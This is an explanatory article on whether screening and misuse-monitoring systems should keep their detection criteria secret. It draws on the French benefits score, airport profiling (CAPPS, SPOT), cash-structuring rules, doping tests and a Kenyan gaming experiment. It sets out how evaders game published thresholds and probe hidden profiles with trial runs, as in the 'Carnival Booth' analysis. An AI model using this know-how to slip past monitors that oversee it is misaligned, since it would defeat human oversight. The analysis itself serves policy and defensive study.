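# Secrecy of Detection Criteria in Screening and Misuse-Monitoring Systems

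## What a screening system consists of and which parts can be secret

A screening system picks a small number of cases out of a large population so that someone can examine them more closely. Airports use one to choose passengers for extra searches, tax offices to choose returns for audit, banks to choose payments to hold back, and AI companies to choose conversations for review. Few operators can inspect everybody, so each needs a selection rule, which consists of a set of features, a weight for each feature, and a cut-off. The system flags any case that meets the rule. Evaders are people who have what the system is meant to detect and who change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. Operators commonly keep the rule secret to make evasion harder. This also hides the rule from everyone else, including harmless people who are flagged by mistake and researchers who want to know whether the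 rule works.

### One decision, from data to consequence

The French family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), provides an unusually complete example because it published most of its screening rule in January 2026. Its local funds pay housing aid, income support and other benefits to 13.8 million households a month. The amounts depend largely on what households declare about their income, work and family, and these declarations contain errors. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the statistical score that helps inspectors choose which files to check.

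The data are records that the funds already hold, such as children's ages, income and benefits received. Cnaf left out nationality, sex and address, as well as log-ins, phone contacts and the results of earlier inspections. Its statisticians used 12,000 randomly drawn files, which inspectors had checked, to find out which features are associated with overpayment. If they had used files selected by an older score, the new score would have been based only on people the older one had flagged. The target is an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasts at least six months, and 18% of the randomly drawn files contained one.

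The model for the period before March 2025, when the state began to pre-fill income declarations nationwide, uses 17 features, and the model for the period after it uses 11. Each feature has an odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of a large overpayment if everything else stays the same. In the first model, drawing more than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people on low wages, has an odds ratio of 2.7. A household that does so always draws more than €200 a month in benefits overall, which has an odds ratio of 1.5, so its odds are about four times those of a household with neither feature. A file managed by a legal guardian has an odds ratio of 0.3.

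Cnaf gives the formula that joins the two models in a later edition of the note, Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026):

Score = (P1 × model 1 + P2 × model 2) / min(24, months on file)

P1 is the part of the last 24 months before pre-filling began, and P2 is the rest. For a score dated 1 September 2026, P1 is six months and P2 is eighteen months in most of the country, so the first model makes up a quarter of the result.

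Software scores every household each month and sorts the files from the highest score to the lowest. There is no automatic cut-off, so a high place on the list is the nearest thing to a flag. Inspectors work from the list but also consider other information and, for home visits, the route. In practice, the cut-off depends on capacity, since more inspections mean going further down the list. Under the previous model, 37% of the files that scored 0.9 or more went twelve months without a check, according to a working group of Cnaf's ethics committee. The funds also still inspect 6,000 randomly drawn files a year.

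In 2024 the older version of the score led to 166,000 inspections, a third of them on site and the rest on paper. An inspection can end in a demand for repayment, a finding that the fund owes the household arrears, or no change. Inspectors classed 7% of these cases as fraud, so as far as they could tell, most of the people the score flagged were not evading anything.

### Which parts an operator can hide

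How much of this an operator can hide depends on who is looking.

| Part | From the public | From the person screened | From the staff who inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Yes | Only what third parties supply | No, they read the file |
| Features | Yes | Yes, though people guess | Mostly |
| Weights and cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes, a ranked list is enough |
| Which cases chance will pick | Yes | Yes, until the inspection | Yes, until the draw |
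| Flag | Yes | Yes, until someone acts on it | Only the reason for it |
| Inspection | Yes, case by case | Rarely | No |
| Consequence | Yes, case by case | Rarely | No |

The middle of the process is the easiest part to keep secret. Claimants fill in the declaration and receive the repayment letter, so they know much of the input and all of the output. The weights can also be kept from inspectors, who can do their job with just a sorted list. This removes one source of leaks, but an inspector who doesn't know why a file ranks high can't explain the ranking to the household and may not notice when it is absurd.

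An operator has to show auditors anything about its screening system only if a law or contract requires it. When France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, certifies the accounts, it checks whether Cnaf's random sample is representative. An outside body can therefore see parts of a system that the public cannot.

### Levels of disclosure

An operator can separately disclose that the system exists, what it is for, which features count, the exact rule with its weights and cut-off, and the result for a particular person. It can also disclose only part of the rule, the direction of each feature's effect, so that people know what raises a score but not by how much.

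An operator can reveal a system's results while keeping its criteria secret. In 1998, US airports began using CAPPS, a prescreening program that picked out some passengers as "selectees", whose checked bags were screened for explosives. The program's existence and purpose were public. The government kept the passenger features that the program used classified, although press reports mentioned demographic and flight details, frequent-flyer status and method of payment. Yet passengers knew whether they had been selected because an indicator on the boarding pass showed it, according to *Making Skies Safer* (2008), an article from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

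Cnaf, by contrast, moved toward disclosure. It had refused to release the code in use, and La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, had published the code and weights of an earlier model. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a Cnaf press kit, announced that the agency was putting the source code online for the first time, including the features, their weights and how they combine. A household can now use its own records to estimate its score roughly. It still can't predict whether it will be inspected, because the formula doesn't include staff discretion or the random draw.

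### Kerckhoffs's principle, and why a selection rule is not a key

Cryptographers have long agreed that a cipher's security should depend only on keeping its keys secret. In an 1883 article on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a cipher system need no secrecy and cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. In the modern form of his principle, given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), everything except the choice of keys should count as public knowledge, including the algorithm. Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Designers may still keep an algorithm secret, but they should build the system as though the enemy already had it.

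Kerckhoffs also asked for keys that correspondents could change easily. Petitcolas concludes from the two requirements that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and be able to replace them quickly.

A selection rule does badly on this test. Two correspondents can use a key that no one else has, but Cnaf applies the same weights to 13.8 million households, so a single leak helps every evader among them. An eavesdropper also learns almost nothing about a good cipher's key, however many messages they collect. By contrast, a screening decision follows from the rule and from facts that the person already knows, so each decision to flag them or not narrows down what the rule could be.

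The hardest part is replacing the weights, because new weights have to predict overpayment, whereas a new key can be any random string. The statisticians need fresh inspections and will probably end up with weights close to the old ones if conditions haven't changed much. Cnaf designed its previous model in 2018 on data from October 2015 to March 2017, brought it into use at the end of 2019 and replaced it in January 2026. It also intends to freeze the new model for several years, partly to keep the score's own results from influencing it. The random draw is the only component that resembles a key, because it is new each time and knowing a past draw doesn't help an evader.

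For most of its history, the case against obscurity rested on experience. Park and Park (2026) try to prove it in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In their game, hackers choose whether to search a system for flaws. Searching an open system costs nothing, while searching a closed one has a cost. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit them and tend to gain more from finding one. The extra cost of searching a closed system therefore deters good hackers more than bad ones. With enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaw found first by a bad hacker.

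Only part of this carries over to screening. Outsiders who can read a rule may well find mistakes in it, which the operator can then correct. But the model is about flaws that somebody can fix, while the usual fear about a selection rule is that a sound one stops working once people know it. If high benefit payments do go with overpayment, Cnaf has no error to correct when an evader learns this. Park and Park also leave out what happens after discovery, and their result does not necessarily extend to the case where examining even an open system takes every hacker a little effort.

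### Pavlovic's case for some obscurity

In *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011), the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic attacks Kerckhoffs's principle itself, using a distinction from game theory. In a game of imperfect information, such as poker between players who know each other's habits, the cards are hidden but each player's "type" (preferences and ways of playing) is known. In a game of incomplete information, the type is hidden too. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security is the first kind of game, with the key as the hidden card and the lock as the known type. Pavlovic thinks real security is the second kind, and that a defender gains by studying the attacker's type and obscuring his own.

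His everyday example is the child-proof lock, which has no key and works only because a toddler doesn't understand the mechanism. Film DVDs are similar because each disc has to carry its own decryption key, so the protection depends on people not knowing where to find it. This kind of obscurity weakens over time, and the defender has to renew it. He also notes that someone defending a wall must guard every approach, since an attacker needs only one. Once the attacker is inside, however, the defender can detect him from a single telltale marker, so he has to hide them all. Evaders who don't know which features a screening system checks face the same problem.

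Pavlovic also proposes a more technical idea, logical complexity, which is the number of steps it takes to work out an attack from a description of the system, as opposed to the number it takes to run the attack. A system could be safe because an attack is very hard to devise, even if it is easy to run. He offers this as an idea for research, with a toy model but no method for building such a system. It seems a poor fit for a selection rule, because someone who learns that a certain way of paying for a ticket attracts a search can easily pay another way. The argument about markers is stronger here, but it depends on keeping evaders ignorant, which is difficult because screening decisions leak information.

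### Base rates and false positives

Pavlovic adds that profiling flags many harmless cases, called false positives, and that operators should set high thresholds. The number of false positives depends mostly on the base rate, the share of all cases that are actually of the kind sought.

Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are offenders, and that a rule flags 80% of offenders and 1% of everyone else. The rule flags 80 offenders and misses 20. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Only about 0.8% of the 10,079 flags are correct, so an inspector would check about 126 flagged people for each offender found. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

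| Assumption changed | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| The rule flags every offender | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| The rule flags 0.1% of harmless people | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Half of the 80 learn to evade | 40 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 18% of the population are offenders | 144,000 | 8,200 | 94.6% |

Catching every offender barely raises the share of flags that are correct, because nearly all flags come from the harmless majority. The last row uses the 18% that Cnaf found for large overpayments, though not Cnaf's actual error rates, and shows that the same rule produces a much higher share of correct flags when the thing sought is common. INFORMS notes that most airport alarms are false because threats there are so rare, and that no system can minimise both false alarms and missed threats. For example, letting everyone board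 unscreened would cause no false alarms but miss every threat.

Low base rates strengthen the arguments both for and against secrecy. When the system flags someone, the operator doesn't yet know whether that person is one of the 80 offenders or one of the 9,999 harmless people, so it can't offer explanations to the harmless without also offering them to the offenders. Withholding explanations leaves about 125 harmless people uninformed for each offender. If offenders learn to evade the system, the false flags will continue because the harmless people will behave as before.

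### Gaming and accountability

The argument for secrecy is that evaders can use a published rule to work out what to change, and those who bother to read it may be the ones an operator most wants to catch. But secrecy also weakens accountability, because people subject to a hidden rule have to take its accuracy and fairness on trust. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and its allies went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, alleging that Cnaf's score discriminates against the poorest. They report that the national Ombudsperson agreed in an opinion to the court. Cnaf replies in its note that a score for means-tested benefits cannot avoid taking economic circumstances into account, and that households with no income would face more inspections if it selected households purely at random.

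In a court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) points out that Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of its source code before the Conseil d'État on 20 January 2026, five days after putting the new model's code online.

Cnaf may itself produce some evidence on gaming. It plans to compare what inspectors find using the score with what they would find by drawing households at random or by picking those with the largest benefit totals. If claimants learn to exploit the published weights, the score's advantage over the random draw should shrink, although a change in benefit law could also shrink it.

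## How people change their behaviour around a rule they know

A published rule helps evaders only if they can change the features it uses and would gain more than they lose by doing so. French claimants can now read the weights in Cnaf's score, but many could do little with the knowledge. For example, a household that receives a large *prime d'activité* would have to give up some of the money to lower that part of its score, and most would presumably rather risk an inspection.

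### The decision to adapt

Suppose a smuggler thinks that avoiding a search is worth $5,000 to him, and that buying his plane ticket earlier would cost him $300. If he knows that late bookings attract searches, he books early. If he thinks there is only a one in twenty chance that booking dates matter, the expected gain is $250 and he doesn't bother. In general, a person adapts when

p × G > C + F

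where G is the gain from a better outcome, p is the chance that the change will produce it, C is the cost of the change, and F is the expected penalty if the change is itself an offence. Publishing the rule raises p and leaves the other terms alone.

How much people change their behaviour depends on how the rule scores it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, assume that each further step away from a person's normal behaviour costs more than the last, so that a change of size d costs ½ × c × d², where c is larger for features that are harder to alter. If the rule gives a reward of b for each unit of a feature, a person gains most by changing that feature by b / c. In their experiment in Kenya, described below, one rule added 0.625 US cents to a person's payment for each phone call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. They estimated c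 at 0.48 for calls and 0.035 for texts. The formula therefore predicts about one extra call and eleven fewer texts a week, although the reward per call was larger.

When a rule has a cut-off, people either cross it or stay where they are. Someone at distance d from the cut-off will cross if ½ × c × d² is less than G, or equivalently if d is less than √(2G / c). People who cross have no reason to go further, so those who started near the cut-off cluster just past it, which economists call bunching. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found a sudden jump in the number of households just on the eligible side in Colombia after the government gave local officials the formula for the poverty score that determines eligibility for benefits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the Kenyan study, cites their estimate that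 the manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. There were also stories of families hiding assets and borrowing children.

Some people who know a rule stay under its cut-off while carrying on as before, like an importer who splits a shipment into parcels below the customs limit. Others disguise a feature the rule uses. When a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, households under-reported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. Still others change the conduct itself, like a borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments hurt her credit score. The first two responses make the rule less accurate, whereas the borrower has actually become a better risk.

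### Which features can be gamed

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can game an algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Officials nevertheless tend to treat any disclosure as dangerous, and the paper collects several examples. The US tax authority, the IRS, keeps secret its formula for choosing returns to audit and the score it gives each taxpayer. The head of an FBI tracking unit said in an affidavit that discussing its phone-tracking equipment in court would help suspects develop countermeasures. A spokesperson for the Baltimore County police would not say what legal requirements applied to such equipment.

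They start with the proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for something the operator cannot observe. They ask how closely the proxy tracks what matters, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to a wrong decision. The answers differ greatly between two of their examples.

| | Height, in hiring someone to stock shelves | A last-minute cash plane ticket, in looking for drug smugglers |
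|---|---|---|
| How closely does it track what matters? | Loosely, since a short worker can use a step ladder | Loosely, since honest people also buy late and pay cash |
| Can people alter it? | No | Yes, by booking two weeks ahead with a card |
| Does altering it cause a wrong decision? | The question doesn't arise | Yes, the smuggler still carries drugs and avoids the search |

Telling a job candidate who is 5'1" that height counts doesn't help her cheat, but it lets her object that short people are better at filling the lower shelves. A rule that flags tickets bought late with cash is easier to game, but a drug smuggler may buy that way because cash leaves fewer records and he may not know two weeks ahead when the drugs will arrive. If he needs both habits to stay in business, he can't easily give them up, and the rule keeps working after it is public.

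Cofone and Strandburg give several other reasons to expect little gaming. An operator can nearly always publish what a system is built to predict, because people can't change it. People also rarely have access to records held by third parties. When a model combines many features in complicated ways, an evader may have to alter several together, which is harder than altering one. An operator could therefore publish the list of features and keep the weights secret. In some cases, fooling the system corrects a mistake, as when a job applicant changes the name on an application to get past a biased screen.

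These are good arguments against blanket secrecy. A criminal could probably do little with the legal requirements that the Baltimore County police would not disclose. But the article contains no count of real systems, and "narrow" describes how many situations allow gaming, which may be a poor guide to the harm. An airport could screen for a hundred features that nobody can exploit and still miss the one smuggler it most wanted to find. A complicated model is also easy to game if its output depends mostly on one feature that people can change.

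Their mortgage example seems too optimistic as well. They say Canadian banks can publish their lending criteria because nobody can game income, employment or liquid assets. Income is hard to game when somebody verifies it, but before 2008 many American borrowers overstated their incomes on loans for which the lender didn't check.

### Cash deposits and the $10,000 threshold

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury. The threshold dates from the 1970s and was still $10,000 in 2025, when members of Congress introduced bills to raise it to $30,000. Judged by the three questions above, the threshold looks very easy to game. The size of a deposit is weak evidence of whether the money is criminal, anybody can make two deposits instead of one, and splitting a deposit does not make the money any less criminal.

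In 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay a gambling debt. Staff told him that they would have to report a cash payment over $10,000, so he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than that amount. Congress had made this a crime, called structuring, two years earlier. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors still have to show that a person meant to avoid the report, so splitting a deposit is a crime only if the person knows about the reporting rule.

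The criminal penalty adds to F in the evader's calculation. The government has a second, less predictable layer of detection. A bank that suspects structuring involving $5,000 or more must file a suspicious activity report, and the law forbids it to tell the customer. The public knows the $10,000 figure but not which patterns a particular bank's software looks for, and those patterns can include attempts to stay under the published figure. Someone who deposits $9,500 on four successive days avoids the automatic report but gives the bank a good reason to file the confidential one.

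It is hard to measure how often people split deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. Automatic reports cover only transactions above the threshold, so they leave out the deposits that would show bunching just below it. Suspicious activity reports cover smaller deposits, but only where a bank noticed something.

People with legal income also make deposits just under the reporting threshold. The IRS seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who regularly deposited cash from her Mexican restaurant in Iowa, then dropped the case in 2014. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of IRS structuring investigations and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. Investigators seem to have mostly caught people who knew about the threshold but didn't know that structuring deposits to avoid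 it was a crime, whereas professional money launderers know both.

### Testosterone limits in sport

Anti-doping authorities had a similar problem with a published limit. Synthetic testosterone is hard to tell from the body's own, so laboratories tested athletes' urine for the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related steroid that does not improve performance. The ratio is around 1 in many men, and taking testosterone raises it. From the early 1980s, a ratio above 6 counted as suspicious, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) lowered the limit to 4 in 2005.

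An athlete with a natural testosterone-to-epitestosterone ratio of 1 was well below the limit, so he could take small doses of testosterone without exceeding it. He could also disguise the doping by taking epitestosterone, which lowers the ratio. BALCO, the Californian laboratory at the centre of a doping scandal in 2003, supplied a cream containing both hormones.

Some athletes hardly needed to adapt. In a trial published in 2008, Jenny Schulze and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden gave 55 men a single 500 mg dose of testosterone. Among the men who lacked both copies of a gene that helps the body excrete testosterone, 40% did not reach a ratio of 4 in the next 15 days. This deletion is especially common in East Asia. A single limit was therefore too lenient for some athletes, while others with naturally high ratios risked a false positive.

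In 2014 WADA added steroids to its Athlete Biological Passport, which compares athletes with their own past results. The software starts with the general population's range and narrows it as an athlete's samples accumulate. A reading of 3 would pass under the old limit, but it stands out in someone whose earlier readings were all close to 1. The laboratory can then test the carbon isotopes in the sample, which usually differ between synthetic and natural testosterone.

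WADA did not need to hide how the passport works because it had made the proxy track doping more closely. To stay inside their personal range, athletes have to take less of the drug, which also reduces the benefit. Very small doses can still go undetected. In 2011, Michael Ashenden and colleagues reported that the blood version of the passport flagged none of ten volunteers given such doses of EPO, a hormone that increases red blood cells, for up to twelve weeks.

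### A field experiment in Kenya

Neither case shows how much accuracy a rule loses because people know it, since nobody ran a hidden version alongside the public one. Björkegren and colleagues ran both versions in Kenya, where many lenders score applicants by how they use their phones and borrowers try to learn what raises their credit limits. Regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that imitated a lender's and paid rewards instead. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults with smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts and battery use, and set each person a new challenge every week.

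In the early weeks, the researchers measured how hard each feature was to change. In some weeks participants had no reason to change anything, and in others the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers estimated that outgoing calls were about 14 times as hard to change as outgoing texts, and incoming calls more than 30 times as hard. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.

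When people know a rule, much of the loss in the score's accuracy comes from differences in how far they change their behaviour. If everyone sent ten fewer texts, the order of the scores would stay the same and the operator could correct for the shift. When some people change much more than others, the score partly measures how good they are at gaming it.

In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a given trait, such as high income or intelligence. Everyone knew the target and the reward, but the app showed the rule only to a randomly chosen group. This group saw the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders, according to the online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. One formula started at 200 shillings, took off 1 for every 10 texts sent and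 added 5 for every 10 calls made, with a further deduction for evening texts. Nobody who had seen the rule for a target later received a hidden rule for the same target.

The researchers also compared two ways of building the rule. They fitted the standard version to people's ordinary behaviour. They fitted the robust version to how they predicted people would behave once they knew the rule, using estimates from the early weeks of how hard each behaviour was to change. The robust version gives less weight to features that people can easily change. In the rule for income, the standard version deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the robust version deducted 0.107 cents and left out incoming texts.

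The table shows the typical error in dollars, averaged over all the targets. The error is the gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual characteristics.

| | Hidden | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased the error by 23%. Replacing the hidden standard rule with a published robust one increased it by 9.3%, compared with about 8% in the 2020 version of the paper. The price of opacity for the standard rule (hidden error minus published error) was therefore −$0.86, meaning that secrecy reduced the error. These averages have sizeable margins of error, and for the income target alone the difference between the two published rules was not statistically significant.

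Participants who couldn't see the rule were bad at guessing it. Björkegren and colleagues found that 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction. Among participants who could see the rule, 75% of the changes went in the right direction, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be informative on their own.

The results partly support Cofone and Strandburg. Some features were far harder to change than others, and an operator that allowed for this lost much less by publishing. But ordinary users gamed the rules within a week. These rules were simple, with at most three features, several of which anyone with a phone could change. The experiment did not test publishing the features without the weights, since participants saw either the whole formula or none of it. Those who saw none of it guessed poorly, which suggests that this compromise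 might work, at least until people learn the weights some other way.

It is uncertain how far the 23% applies elsewhere. The rules were weak predictors even before anyone gamed them, explaining about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence. Payouts averaged around $4 and participants risked nothing by trying to game the rules, whereas a smuggler has much more to gain and lose by adapting.

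### What adaptation does to the flags

Everyone in the Kenyan experiment wanted a larger payment and so had a reason to adapt. When an operator screens for something rare, most people have little reason to adapt because they don't expect the system to flag them. In the earlier example, if half of the 80 offenders whom the rule flagged learn to avoid it, 40 true flags remain alongside the 9,999 false ones. Inspectors then have to check about 251 people for each offender they find, up from 126.

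The operator could easily overlook this. The total number of flags falls by only 0.4%, from 10,079 to 10,039, which is well within chance variation. The number of offenders found falls by half, but that could also mean there are fewer offenders.

Harmless people may also adapt if the rule is public and inspections are a nuisance. Suppose half of those the rule used to flag start booking earlier or paying by card. That leaves 40 true flags and about 5,000 false ones, so 0.8% of flags are correct, the same share as before anyone adapted. Inspectors have half as much work and harmless people face half as many searches, but the rule now misses 60 of the 100 offenders instead of 20. An operator that judged the rule only by its share of correct flags would see no change. To find the 40 additional offenders that the rule now misses, the operator would have to inspect some of the people it did not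 flag.

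## How outsiders learn a rule that was never published

Secrecy makes an evader less sure which change in behaviour will avoid detection, but the uncertainty may not last. Somebody may leak the rule, or staff who apply it may talk. People may compare the passengers or taxpayers that a system flags with those it doesn't. An evader can also probe the system by submitting trial cases and watching the outcome. Probing rarely reveals the whole rule, but an evader may need only one case that gets through.

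### The leak of an airport checklist

In March 2015 somebody leaked to The Intercept, a news site, the scoring sheet for SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), a program in which US airport officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, had not classified the sheet but had never released it. The Intercept (2015) described a 92-point checklist on which whistling scored one point, a cold stare two and an apparent disguise three. Some features lowered the score. For example, a couple who seemed to be married lost two points if both were over 55.

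The Intercept said only that its source was concerned about the quality of the program. Two former managers of the officers also criticised it anonymously. One said that virtually every passenger would show several of the listed behaviours, so officers could use the sheet to justify stopping anyone they liked. ABC News' *Yawning, Whistling Might Get You Flagged at Airport Security* reported that TSA would neither confirm nor deny using the listed signs. Such a refusal leaves an evader some doubt about whether a leaked list is genuine and current.

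SPOT's rule was hard to keep secret because officers scored passengers by eye, so every officer had to know it, whereas a rule that runs in software can be known to far fewer people. By 2012 there were about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. If each independently had a one in 10,000 chance of passing on a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% a year and 91% over eight years.

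### The evidence behind the checklist

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had examined SPOT before the leak. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people judging deception from behaviour are right about 54% of the time, little better than chance. TSA had spent about $900 million on the program since 2007. Officers' referrals for extra screening ranged from zero to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret some of the behaviours differently.

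A study for the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, had seemed to support the program. It found SPOT 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. GAO thought the comparison was unfair, especially for arrests. Officers called the police once a passenger's score passed a threshold. Passengers SPOT had selected already had many points, while those selected at random started with few or none and so were less likely to meet a police officer. The officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen and may have searched the random ones less carefully. GAO concluded that the study could not show whether SPOT worked. The department disagreed with GAO's analysis and rejected its advice to limit funding.

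Secrecy had also hindered the department's own review. The department asked 12 outside experts to assess the study's methods but did not show them the individual behaviours, the data or the full report, and several said this made their job harder. GAO saw the behaviours but had to leave them out of its public report.

TSA later cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO auditors read all 178 for *Aviation Security* (2017) and found that 175 were not valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support. Most were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations or screenshots of medical websites. That left 28 of the 36 signs without valid evidence. TSA ended SPOT as a separate program in fiscal year 2017.

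The leak probably did very little harm to airport security. An evader gains from seeing a rule only if it would otherwise have caught him, and there was no good evidence that this one would have.

### Working backwards from the flags

Outsiders can also learn about a rule without seeing any document. In 1997 Charles Simonyi, then Microsoft's chief architect, wrote in *Slate* that security staff had unpacked his hand luggage trip after trip, and that he eventually realised a label on his bags was singling him out. The CAPPS program was not yet in general use, so he presumably matched an older profile.

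Simonyi had learned his own status but not which features had caused it. To find those, someone would have to compare many passengers. Suppose 2% of travellers pay cash, but 15 out of 20 flagged passengers did. The rule then very likely includes cash payment or something closely tied to it. But if cash buyers also tend to book late, the comparison can't easily separate the two. It also reveals little about the weights or the cut-off. People can infer a rule badly wrong, as participants in the Kenyan experiment did when they couldn't see it.

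### Carnival Booth

An organised group can avoid this difficulty because it doesn't have to know the features. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) made this argument about CAPPS, which they call CAPS, in *Carnival Booth*, a paper they wrote for a course at MIT eight months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Since the profile was secret, they pieced together an account from news reports, interviews with airport staff, congressional records and software companies' prototypes.

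As outsiders understood airline passenger screening, software compared a passenger's ticket-buying history with a secret profile and calculated a threat index. It flagged the passengers with the highest scores on each flight, plus a few at random. By 2002 a flag could affect more than checked bags, leading to questioning, a separate queue, or a search of hand luggage or the body.

Their argument depends on three assumptions:

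- Travellers can tell whether the program has selected them, which was hard to miss once a flag meant a visible search.
- The profile stays much the same for long periods. Chakrabarti and Strauss inferred this from the Justice Department's practice of reviewing it only periodically.
- Someone who travels with no weapon and no criminal plan goes free, however high the score.

If all this is true, a group can learn from harmless trips which of its members the program ignores, and later rely on one of them. The paper's title compares this to a fairground booth where anyone can step up and see if they win. The paper argues that terrorists already understood the idea, citing a *Newsweek* report that the September 11 hijackers rode the same flights in the weeks beforehand. This is suggestive, but people planning a hijacking had other reasons to make such trips.

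Suppose a fixed profile flags each of five people with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that it flags all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, so the chance that it leaves at least one unflagged is about 99.8%. As long as neither the profile nor an unflagged person's record changes, the profile won't flag that person on the next trip either.

If the airport instead picks a new random 30% of passengers for every trip, the chance that at least one of the five gets through the first trip unflagged is still 99.8%. But that person has the same 30% chance of being flagged on the next trip as the other four, so the five can't use earlier trips to predict who will be flagged.

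A more accurate profile makes it harder for a small group to find a member who won't be flagged. The table shows the chance that a fixed profile leaves at least one member unflagged.

| Chance that the profile flags each member | One person | Five people | Twenty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 41% | 88% |

These figures also hold only if the members differ in ways that affect whether the profile flags them. If they are so alike that the profile flags either all of them or none, twenty people have no better chance than one.

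### How the profile compares with random search

Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two airports that could each search 8% of passengers closely. One chose 6% by profile and 2% by chance, while the other chose all 8% by chance. They assumed that a close search would catch an armed terrorist 75% of the time and the ordinary checkpoint 25% of the time, and said that they had chosen these rates arbitrarily. If the profile flags a terrorist with probability c, the first airport catches him with probability

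0.75 × (0.02 + c) + 0.25 × (0.98 − c) = 0.26 + 0.5c

The second airport catches him with probability 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92, or 29%. The profile is therefore worth having only if c is more than 6%. With unlimited trial trips, a group could find someone for whom c is zero. The first airport would then catch him 26% of the time, three percentage points less than random search. (The paper puts the gap at four points, but its own figures give three.)

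A computer simulation tested how many trial trips it would take to learn whether someone could reliably escape a flag. A single trip isn't conclusive, because the screening program ranked passengers against others on the same flight, and someone who escapes a flag on one flight may rank higher on the next. The simulation drew threat scores from bell curves with a standard deviation of 20. In one version terrorists averaged 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30, and in another they averaged 70 and 20. Each trial flight carried 75 other passengers. The simulation ran 7,000 simulated attacks for each pair of curves and each number of trial trips.

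The profile did worse than random search when the simulated group required four unflagged trips before an attack, and its scores were useless for identifying the attacker when the group required six. Changing the curves made little difference, and Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that even a highly accurate profile would fail.

This seems too strong, because the simulation measured how often the airport caught people who had already passed the trials and ignored how hard it was to find them. If the cut-off is set at the top 6% of ordinary passengers, the profile flags about 29% of terrorists under the first pair of curves and about 83% under the second. Facing the better profile, a group would have to try about six members, on average, to find one who passed even a single trip, so a small group might have nobody suitable.

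The profile also does much better against attackers who haven't probed. If it flags 30% of them, the formula gives a 41% chance of an arrest, compared with 29% under random search. With those numbers, the profile is worse overall only if more than four in five attackers probe first and get c down to zero. The paper's claim that any such profile is less secure than random search is true of well-organised groups, which may be the attackers that matter most.

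Chakrabarti and Strauss wanted the government to scrap CAPPS unless it could hide the flags, and to spend the money on better checks for everyone. In their model, raising the ordinary checkpoint's detection rate from 25% to 40% increases the overall chance of an arrest under random search to about 43%. They also pointed out that a search for weapons is harder to probe than a profile, because a traveller can test it only by carrying a weapon and risking arrest.

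They recommended training staff to ask questions that need a fuller answer and to watch body language and tone of voice. TSA's later experience with SPOT counts against relying on body language. GAO found more promising research on asking unexpected questions, which was not part of SPOT.

### When probing discourages an attack

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, accepted that terrorists could probe the system but disputed how they would respond to what they learned. A terrorist who learns from a trial trip that he will face a thorough search may call off an attack that would have had a fair chance of success.

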